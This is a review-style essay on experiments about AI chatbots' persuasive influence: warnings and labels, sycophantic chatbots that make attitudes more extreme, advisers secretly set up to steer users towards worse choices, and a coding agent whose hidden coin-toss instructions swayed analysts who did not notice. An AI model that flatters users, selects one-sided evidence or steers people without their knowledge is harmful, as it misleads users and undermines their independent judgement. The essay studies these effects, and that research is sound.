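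The warning worked about equally well whether or not people had trusted AI at the start, and party made no clear difference either. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their side. The partisan warnings raised this suspicion in both parties, and the difference between the parties was no longer significant.

To see how suspicion changed the conversations, DiGiuseppe and Robison also had another language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. They combined about 30 comparisons per transcript into a score. People who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they dismissed the chatbot or stopped paying attention. This suggests that distrust isn't only a shortcut for people who don't want to think, since they would be expected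 to write less. ChatGPT also had to answer tougher objections in its three replies. The warning may therefore have reduced persuasion partly by making the conversation harder for ChatGPT and partly by making people give less credit to the same arguments.

### Warnings that a chatbot may be trying to persuade

A warning can reduce persuasion without mentioning political parties. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. The warning added that models may emphasise one side of an issue and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. It draws on research on persuasion knowledge, which holds that people resist influence once they recognise an attempt to influence them.

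In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers measured opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, which averaged four questions about housing and a choice of which charity should receive $100. People who had read a warning were 1.81 points less persuaded than those who had not (95 per cent confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced opinion change by 3.23 points, a result just short of statistical significance. A longer version that also revealed which side the chatbot would take reduced it by 3.50 points. The difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance, so revealing the chatbot's side seems to have added little, probably because participants could work it out from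 the conversation.

Orchinik and Rand's main estimate, which combines both experiments, is that the warning reduced opinion change by 48.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 36.8 to 59.5. That figure may be too high. When they combined the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point change without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently. Also, if a small unwarned group changes its opinion a lot by chance, the percentage reduction on that topic looks larger and tends to look more precise, so it counts for more in the combined estimate.

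On the other hand, the chatbots mostly argued against people's first answers, so some of the 8.42 points is probably regression to the mean. If so, the loss of real persuasion is larger than a quarter. The experiments are strong evidence that the warning worked, but the estimate of "about half" is less certain than the published interval suggests.

The warning did not significantly lower trust in generative AI. Average trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 2.4 points. Persuasion dropped substantially, however, which a measure of general trust alone would have missed. People may think AI is mostly reliable and still be wary of a chatbot that might have been set up to argue with them, which could explain the difference.

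*Train Yourself as an LLM* found something similar with a longer lesson, in which participants spent about 15 minutes playing a language model in training. The exercise made them harder to persuade and raised their AI knowledge scores but did not change their trust in AI. Neither trust nor self-reported knowledge predicted who was persuaded. The exercise reduced persuasion for both ethical and unethical purposes, so it seems to have made people more resistant in general without making them better at telling honest persuasion from manipulation. Trust did predict persuasion in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, but those compared people who already differed in trust.

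### Labels that say who wrote the message

Telling people that a message comes from an AI seems to affect their ratings more than their opinions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 801 Americans to imagine themselves in a personal conflict, such as one between friends or relatives. The conflicts came from an online forum whose readers had judged the person in the participant's position to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour. An AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that another person had written theirs.

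People rated the same replies more highly when they thought a human had written them. On seven-point scales, the human label added 0.64 points for quality, 0.56 for trust in the adviser's competence and 1.09 for trust in the adviser's integrity. The label had no significant effect on how far participants felt they were in the right, or on how willing they were to apologise or make amends. What the reply argued had a large effect on both. Landes and colleagues had found much the same with advice they attributed to a philosopher.

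Participants in the experiment who thought the adviser was more objective responded more strongly to its verdict on their behaviour. That correlation alone might suggest that making an adviser seem more reputable would increase its influence, but the randomly assigned human label raised trust by up to one point without increasing influence. Participants may instead have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them. It is also possible that objectivity does matter but that the label changed other impressions, such as warmth or good intentions.

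Cheng and colleagues cite another experiment with the same conclusion, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2026). DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a 2025 paper by Boissin and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought the AI was human. Persuasion by chatbots therefore doesn't seem to depend on a special respect for machines.

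| What people learned | Effect on ratings | Effect on opinions or judgements |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot leans towards the other party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Persuasiveness −0.31 SD, trust in AI −0.10 SD | 28% less opinion change |
| AI may be set up to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | Trust in AI −0.8 points out of 100, not significant | 48% less opinion change, by the main estimate |
| An AI wrote the reply, not a person (Cheng and colleagues) | Quality −0.64 and trust in integrity −1.09 on seven-point scales | No significant difference |

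The effective warnings probably worked because they gave people a reason to doubt the particular arguments they were about to read. A chatbot that leans towards the other side or has instructions to persuade may leave out the best evidence against its position, so even its accurate claims deserve less weight. Knowing only that a machine wrote something gives people much less reason to suspect such omissions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice, which told people that someone had instructed the chatbot to change their opinion, also fits this explanation.

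The failure of the even-handed warning does too. That warning described bias as something left over after developers had tried to remove it, and didn't say which way the bias might go or whether anyone intended it. Orchinik and Rand's general warning didn't give a direction either, but it did mention motives. However, these experiments differed in their topics, chatbots and participants, and nobody has yet compared all the warnings and labels in one experiment. The ratings in the table also measure different things, since a reader can think less of one reply while trusting AI in general as much as before.

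### Making an opinion more extreme

Sycophantic chatbots offer a way to study liking, because people tend to enjoy agreement. But an agreeable chatbot usually pushes people further in the direction they already lean, so an average across users can hide its influence. Suppose one user rates their support for gun control at 30 out of 100 and another at 70. After each talks with a chatbot that agrees with them, their ratings are 22 and 78. The average is still 50, although both opinions have moved by 8 points.

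Researchers can detect such changes by measuring extremity, which is the distance from the middle of the scale:

extremity = |opinion − 50|

Both users' extremity has risen from 20 to 28, but neither has changed sides, so it would be misleading to say that the chatbot changed their minds. Extremity also doesn't show whether someone has switched sides. Someone who goes from 40 to 70 has moved from opposition to support, but their extremity has risen by only 10 points, the same as for someone who goes from 70 to 80.

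*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with one of three versions of GPT-4o or talked about cats and dogs. One version was instructed to validate the user's view, another was instructed to question it and open the user up to other perspectives, and the third had no special instructions. Participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation. In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5.

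Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones made them less so. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and tended to choose them when they could. They also thought these chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, though both took a side. Regression to the mean cannot explain the rise in extremity, but it could explain some of the drop after disagreement, so the comparison with people who talked about pets is important.

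The chatbots in these two experiments differed in both tone and content. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and a choice of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, separated tone from content. Some sycophantic chatbots gave facts that supported the user's view and others only validated it. The disagreeable chatbots differed in the same way. The changes in extremity and certainty came mainly from the one-sided facts, while enjoyment came mainly from validation.

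Rathje and colleagues' results are some of the most direct evidence on whether liking a chatbot makes it more influential. Flattery made people enjoy the chatbot more, while selective facts strengthened their attitudes. If a company removed the flattery but kept the selective facts, its chatbot would probably be less enjoyable but entrench opinions nearly as much. This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence that information drives political persuasion, although the information here confirmed what people already thought.

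*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains mathematically why selective facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. Someone who starts with a hypothesis should become more confident when new evidence is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternatives:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

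The formula assumes that the evidence is a fair sample. A sycophantic AI picks examples that fit the hypothesis, so the examples would appear to support it whether or not it were true.

The error can be large. In an invented example, a user thinks a policy has a 60 per cent chance of working, which means odds of 1.5 to 1. Favourable reports are twice as common for policies that work as for those that don't. If the chatbot presents three favourable reports and the user takes them for a fair sample, the odds become 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent. But if the chatbot would have found three favourable reports whether or not the policy worked, they are no evidence that it works, and the user should have stayed at 60 per cent. This can happen even if every report is accurate and the user is right to call the chatbot pleasant and well informed.

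The paper also tested the idea on a task in which participants had to discover the rule behind a number sequence. Among the 105 people who worked with an ordinary GPT model, average confidence in their guess rose by 5.4 points (0.24 SD) between the first and third rounds. Another group received numbers chosen at random from those that fit the true rule, and these often contradicted what they expected. Number puzzles don't involve party loyalty and give people little reason to feel flattered, so the rise in confidence fits an explanation based on selected evidence better than one based on liking.

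### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues studied judgements about right and wrong in people's own lives. They first found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot instructed either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it.

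| Sycophantic minus critical (points on seven-point scales) | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, label varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
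| Likely to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The effects on judgement were smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read about. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support. The chatbot's supportive replies were less likely than its critical ones to mention the other person or discuss their point of view.

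People gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them surer of themselves, but the table does not show that it was more persuasive, because it compares support with criticism and has no neutral group. The gap of 1.03 points in the live conversations could come from the sycophantic chatbot raising people's confidence, the critical one lowering it, or both. If the critical chatbot caused most of the gap, the lower-rated chatbot would be the more persuasive one. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often read it as support.

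The study also can't show whether the advice changed people's minds or strengthened views they already held, because participants judged their behaviour only after receiving it. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants probably already thought they were in the right and became more certain, while others may have felt guilty until the chatbot talked them out of it. Asking the same question before the conversation as well would have distinguished the two groups.

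Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*. Their five studies, with 3,075 participants, concern how people approach their close relationships, so they provide little evidence about political opinions. But their design would help to show whether a difference between chatbots comes from agreement or from challenge. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that active agreement and active challenge may each have an effect, so they compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. In two of the studies, they added a challenging chatbot.

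One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments also tested the effect of a friendly tone separately from that of agreement. The 804 participants read replies in either a warm, informal, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The warm style also didn't raise ratings of quality or people's willingness to return, so it may not have made the adviser much more likeable. Its only significant effect was that agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the tone was warm. The experiment shows that a sycophantic reply can affect people's judgement without a friendly tone, but it doesn't prove that warmth has no persuasive effect.

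### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

These experiments lasted minutes, and liking can change over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

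The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and took a friendly interest in the user. They controlled this with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model warmer and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal, in five steps. Unlike written instructions, a steering vector is hard for a user to override by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

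Over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones, but not more helpful. Moderately friendly versions did best, and the most intensely friendly one put people off. In the first conversation, the relationship-seeking chatbots were rated 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, a fall of 62 per cent, as ratings of the friendly chatbots slipped and ratings of the colder ones rose.

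Attachment showed the opposite trend. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots and grew faster with them over the month, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking something and wanting it, and classify 23 per cent of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A rating from a single conversation can therefore overstate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot later, and it doesn't measure how attached they will become.

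The researchers randomly assigned some participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and the rest, as a comparison, to discuss British policy debates. They report no results on whether anyone's views on the policies changed, so the experiment cannot show whether people grow more or less open to political arguments from a chatbot they have become attached to.

It did measure one set of beliefs, about AI itself. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people's belief that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings was 4.9 points higher than among those with a relationship-avoiding one, though most still thought AI was not conscious. People who had only one conversation showed no such difference. Friendliness may have made people more willing to believe that AI is conscious. But the relationship-seeking chatbots also spoke of their own emotions and experiences, which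 is in effect an argument for that belief. Testing an equally warm chatbot that never claimed to feel anything would help separate the two explanations.

### Male and female voices

Changing a chatbot's voice can change the impression it makes while its instructions stay the same. It is hard to isolate the effect of voice with human persuaders, because men and women may differ in what they say as well as how they sound. Ethan Busby and colleagues, at Brigham Young University and Purdue University, therefore used AI phone calls in an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, reports that they recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025. Participants first answered three questions about spending on national defence and three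 about spending on aid to the poor. The researchers then randomly assigned them one of these topics to discuss.

Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the AI callers used 14 synthetic voices with various accents. In each two- to three-minute call, GPT-4o asked about the participant's position and then argued for the opposite one. Participants knew they would be talking with an AI. On average, the calls moved their answers towards GPT-4o's position. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive.

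Dolan cites two experiments from 2015 in which voters tended to prefer candidates with lower-pitched voices, which they associated with strength and competence. That research might have led one to expect a male advantage, but choosing a leader by voice is different from accepting an argument about the defence budget. The two findings are compatible because a voice could make someone seem more impressive without making their argument any stronger.

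An average effect of zero can also hide effects that cancel out or that appear only for some arguments. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's summary, reports that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflict with stereotypes about women, and that male voices had no such disadvantage. Since callers of both sexes had the same instructions, this would be a clear example of listeners giving the same argument less weight because of who seemed to be making it. Век describes the disadvantage as small and notes that it comes from an exploratory analysis of subgroups, where chance differences are common. Until another experiment replicates it, the finding of no overall difference is more reliable.

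Tone of voice may matter more than gender. Jia, in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, tested voice chatbots on customers in a commercial field experiment. Gentle and stern voices probably differ in how pleasant they sound, but both worked better than a coquettish one. The gender of the voice mattered only in combination with tone. The results also varied with the price of the product, the city and the day of the week, so they are a weak guide to which tone would suit a political argument.

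## What people say about having been influenced

The Americans who took phone calls in Busby and colleagues' study knew that they would be talking with an AI. They could still have failed to notice that it was arguing for one side of the debate over the defence budget, or that their own answers had changed by the end of the call. When researchers write that people did not notice a chatbot's influence, they may mean either of these things or something else.

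### Three kinds of awareness

A user may notice that a chatbot takes a side, that it is trying to persuade them, or that their own view has changed, but they can also miss any of these. One user may see that every fact in a reply favours rent control and conclude only that the facts favour rent control. Another may know that a chatbot has instructions to promote a candidate but wrongly believe that it did not influence them. A third may know that they have dropped an old opinion about tax but remember the chatbot as a neutral source of information.

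| What the user may know | A question that would measure it | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot takes a side | Which side did the chatbot favour? | Compare it with the chatbot's instructions and messages |
| The chatbot is trying to persuade | What was the chatbot trying to do? | Compare it with the chatbot's instructions |
| The user's own view has moved | What did you think before the conversation? | Compare it with the user's recorded first answer |

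Ratings of liking or convincingness don't answer any of these questions, so the similar ratings in the Hong Kong experiment are weak evidence that participants were unaware.

Rathje and colleagues' participants thought that sycophantic chatbots were unbiased. According to The Transmitter, people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also often called such models "objective" or "fair", even when the models only echoed the users' own views.

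People can also rate an AI adviser as helpful when it has steered them towards a worse choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Two of the three advisers were secretly set up to steer people towards a worse option, and they multiplied the odds of preferring one by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 86.8 and 78.9 per cent of participants called these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. A researcher comparing the three ratings might have spotted a problem, but a single user could not make that comparison.

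### ChatGPT's advice on the trolley dilemmas

The best-known evidence that people misjudge a chatbot's influence on their moral views comes from an experiment in December 2022. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, used the same two dilemmas as Tamura and colleagues. When they asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, it sometimes argued for and sometimes against, so they had real ChatGPT answers on both sides. Each participant read one of these answers before judging either the switch or the footbridge dilemma. Some participants were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that the same text came from a moral adviser.

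The advice shifted judgements in both dilemmas. A second paper by the same researchers, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested only the footbridge dilemma and removed the reasons from half the answers. Its figures, below, show how many people thought it right to push the man.

| Footbridge dilemma | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, moral adviser | 72% | 17% |
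| First experiment, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| Second experiment, moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Second experiment, ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| Second experiment, moral adviser, no reasons | 78% | 19% |
| Second experiment, ChatGPT, no reasons | 77% | 23% |

In the first experiment, 80 per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. That figure could be nearly correct, so it doesn't prove that participants were deceiving themselves. Suppose that, without advice, 44 per cent of people would approve of pushing the man. ChatGPT's advice raised approval to 63 per cent in one group and lowered it to 25 per cent in the other, so it would have changed the judgements of about 19 per cent of participants. If all of those participants knew they had been influenced, the other 81 per cent would truthfully say that they would have judged the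 same anyway.

The better evidence that people misjudged the advice's influence comes from which of them said they would have judged differently without it. If these were the people the advice had swayed, reversing their answers should bring both groups back to about 44 per cent. Krügel and colleagues worked out these hypothetical judgements and found that they still depended on the advice, in both dilemmas and for both advisers. In three of the four comparisons, the gap between the groups was at least as large as in the real judgements. This can happen only if those who said they would have judged differently were split about evenly between people who had followed the advice and people who had rejected it. Many of those who followed it must have believed they would have reached the same view alone.

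The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. Excluding so many people after they had read the advice may have made the groups less comparable, but it also means that inattention cannot explain why the remaining participants misjudged how the advice had affected them.

Participants were less confident that the others would have made the same judgement without advice. Only 67 per cent thought so, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical than the others.

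In the second experiment, plausibility ratings also differed without any difference in influence. Participants rated the advice from 0 to 6 for plausibility, which is close to convincingness. ChatGPT's advice scored 3.95 with reasons and 3.29 without, but the reasons made it no more influential. Among people who followed advice that came with reasons, those who thought it came from ChatGPT also found it more plausible than those who thought a moral adviser had written it (4.31 against 3.79), although the text was identical.

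Krügel and colleagues think people take advice because it offers a way out of a hard choice, and justify taking it afterwards. On this account, readers rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower and could not appeal to it, so they would tell themselves that the advice made sense. A simpler possibility is that people expect less of a chatbot and are more impressed when it writes a sensible paragraph. Under either explanation, the rating of the advice depended on more than the message.

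*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed up the first experiment in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, but it had little influence on decisions based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People who tend to worry about making the wrong decision were easier to influence. Trust in AI was unrelated to influence, so asking people how much they trust AI would not have identified those it swayed.

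### Biased suggestions in a writing tool

People may find it even harder to notice influence when an AI's words are part of their own text. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early test in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. They were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph favouring that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

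Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work to more openly political questions in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about an issue such as the death penalty, standardised testing or voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, while an AI offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes were closer to the AI's position. The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, which would be 12.5 points on a 0–100 scale. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias or the change in their own attitudes.

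These people noticed neither the position the AI was taking nor its influence on them, whereas the readers in Krügel and colleagues' study missed only the influence. The setting may explain the difference, because a few words suggested at the end of a half-written sentence look like help with typing, while a chatbot that recommends pushing a man off a bridge has plainly taken a position.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did, and worked on people of all political leanings. The researchers attribute this to users writing the biased view themselves, since people tend to come to believe what they write. This can't be the whole explanation, because Particle.news reports that attitudes also shifted among people who did not accept the suggested text. Reading a suggestion and rejecting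 it may be enough to bring an argument to mind.

Warning people about the AI's bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings and Orchinik and Rand's warning about persuasion and manipulation did weaken persuasion, but in conversations where a chatbot argued openly. A user who doubts a chatbot's argument can answer it, whereas one who refuses an autocomplete suggestion has still read it and may not think of it as an argument.

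A warning after the task is also hard to act on, because people would have to know how far the AI had moved their view to move it back by the same amount. Someone who is told that the assistant was biased but believes it had no effect on them will see no reason to correct their view.

### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic measured influence on professional judgement, and compared it with the explanations people gave for their choices. The choices were analytical ones, not moral or political opinions, so the results show what people's own accounts can leave out rather than how easily a chatbot changes someone's politics. As Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains, people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks,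 such as writing and running code, as well as answering questions.)

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported on 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. The analysts spent about an hour working with Anthropic's agent Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. They then had to recommend expanding or ending the programme. The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to count every farm equally or give large farms more weight.

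A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation, but the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the evidence was clearly against it.

Analysts chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time on the four analytical choices. Half of their choices would have matched the coin toss by chance, so 86 per cent overstates how often the agent made a difference. The effect of the coin is easier to see by comparing how often people picked an option when the agent favoured it with how often they picked it when the agent favoured the alternative:

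effect of the agent's position = 86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

At least 72 in every 100 choices would therefore have been different if the coin had landed the other way. Analysts switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with a position they had already taken.

The coin toss for the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect, of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an analysis the researchers call exploratory, the tosses for the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one.

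When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not forgotten what they did. Yet 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick adds that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

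Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on people's decisions, but none suspected the coin tosses. The agent stated its preference openly and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. In 39 per cent of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about other options.

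Several features of the experiment probably made the agent more influential than it would be in a political discussion. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. For 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analysts stated theirs, and many of them probably had none yet. Few people start a conversation about abortion or immigration without a view. The experiment also used a single task with invented data, and its agent had instructions to take sides. An agent without those instructions still favoured certain options, choosing the same five in 91 per cent of test runs.

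Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI only partly reveals its influence. That is probably right, but the 15 per cent figure is indirect evidence for it, because asking people to justify a choice is different from asking what influenced it.

### Why people misjudge their own opinion change

To report an opinion change accurately, people have to know both their current opinion and their earlier one. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) tested whether people can recall the earlier one. Participants read a text that either agreed or disagreed with their beliefs, then reported their current beliefs and tried to recall their initial ones. Those who read a text they disagreed with were more likely to change their beliefs, and their memories of their initial beliefs tended to shift towards their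 new position. This bias did not depend on how well they had understood the text. *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change* (Jarrett, 2017), a summary for the British Psychological Society, says that people tend to underestimate how far a convincing article has swayed them.

A simple formula shows how much change this kind of memory can hide. If a remembered opinion moves a fraction b of the way from the true starting point to the present opinion, then:

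reported change = (1 − b) × actual change

With b at two thirds, the invented participant who went from 40 to 55 on a question about tax would remember starting at 50 and report a change of 5 points instead of 15. If b were 1, they would report no change, however far they had moved.

If b, the degree to which memory shifts, were the same for everyone, self-reports would understate how much people changed but still rank them correctly. If memory shifts more in some people than in others, the ranking will be unreliable too. Recording people's first answers avoids both problems, because nobody has to remember them.

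Faulty memory cannot explain all the mistakes in these experiments. Krügel and colleagues' participants read the advice before making any judgement, so they had no earlier answer to recall. They had to imagine what they would have thought without the advice. Many of the analysts were probably in a similar position.

The wording of the question is another source of error, and can make people report too much change. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) studied polls that ask whether a piece of news makes people more or less likely to support a politician. In a 2017 poll, 29 per cent of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think most of these voters meant that they supported him anyway. They call this response substitution, in which people use a question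 about one thing to express their view of another, as when a diner who hated the food rates good service as terrible.

Graham and Coppock tested this with a less famous politician, Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator accused of sexual harassment. Some participants read about the accusation and said whether it made them more or less likely to support him. Others were in a randomised experiment where only half read about the accusation before rating their support. Everyone in the experiment then estimated how they would have answered in the other group, which the researchers call the counterfactual format.

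| Effect of the accusation against Cornish | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Said it made them less likely to support him | 87% | 24% |
| Measured effect on support (seven-point scale) | +0.02 | −2.01 |
| Effect according to people's own estimates | −0.49 | −1.07 |

Democrats said that the accusation had turned them against Cornish, but it had no measurable effect on them, probably because few would have supported him anyway. It did most of its damage among Republicans, most of whom said it had made no difference. Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the direct question in this example, but the same problem appeared with other topics. Across 20 comparisons, answers to the direct question pointed the opposite way from the experimental result in 12, and answers in the counterfactual format did so in three. *Errata*, a later correction to the journal article, leaves those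 counts unchanged.

Asking people to state their present opinion first also helped, reducing the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. We would expect this drop if some people had been using the question to express support or opposition.

A chatbot user asked "Did this conversation change your mind?" could make the same substitution. Someone who has always supported rent control might say the chatbot made them more supportive simply because they like the policy. Response substitution may also be one reason people who already agree with a chatbot rate it convincing.

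After people had given their judgement, Krügel and colleagues asked them what they would have judged without the advice. This question was closer to the counterfactual format, which should have reduced response substitution, but participants still misjudged the effect of the advice. That result is consistent with the view of Graham and Coppock, who recommend the counterfactual format because it is less biased than the usual question, but treat the answers as people's beliefs about what influenced them, which may be wrong.

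### Whether a good argument needs a credit

Some of this evidence has a more innocent explanation. When people are asked to justify a choice, they normally give their reasons without saying where they first heard them. An economist explaining why rent control can reduce the supply of housing does not usually name the lecturer who taught the argument. Similarly, an analyst who is persuaded by the agent's case for measuring yield per hectare can honestly repeat that case without naming the agent. On this view, the 77 per cent who repeated the agent's arguments had understood them and been persuaded, and the 15 per cent who mentioned the agent gave more detail than the question required.

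Herdağdelen and colleagues say that participants may have been persuaded by the agent or may have gone along with it. Their figures on explanations do not distinguish between the two. A direct question would be more informative, such as "Would you have chosen this option if the agent had recommended the other one?"

The innocent explanation is less convincing for the choices themselves. Both options were defensible, and the agent usually made the case for only one. A good argument for measuring yield per hectare is a reason to choose it over yield per unit of cost only if the case for the alternative is weaker, and many analysts never asked to hear that case. If the coin had landed the other way, most would have chosen the other option and could have given equally good reasons for it, so their reasons did not explain why they chose one option over the other.

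That explanation also doesn't account for the trolley experiments, where a recommendation without reasons moved people as far as one with reasons. People who saw only the recommendation had no argument to adopt. It also can't explain why Wolfe and Williams' participants misremembered their earlier beliefs, since being persuaded by an excellent text gives people no reason to think they had always agreed with it.

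KIberblick suggests that people who work with agents note which way they lean before they write a prompt, and ask for the best argument on the other side. For someone discussing a political question with a chatbot, this note would serve the same purpose as the first opinion question in an experiment. It would let them see whether their opinion had changed, but not how much of the change the chatbot had caused.

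## Ratings used in place of opinion change when AI models are tested

Many tests of AI persuasion cannot measure opinion change because they never ask anyone for an opinion. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 earlier datasets and benchmarks on persuasion and manipulation. Nine did not check their results against what real people believed or did afterwards. Some used dialogue from films or reality television, and others conversations between language models.

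Ratings are easier to collect than measurements of opinion change because they need only a text and a reader. The reader may be a person or another language model that scores or compares arguments aimed at somebody else. In other studies, participants rate how persuasive a message seems to them.

A few tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade, which doesn't show whether it would change anyone's opinion. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request.

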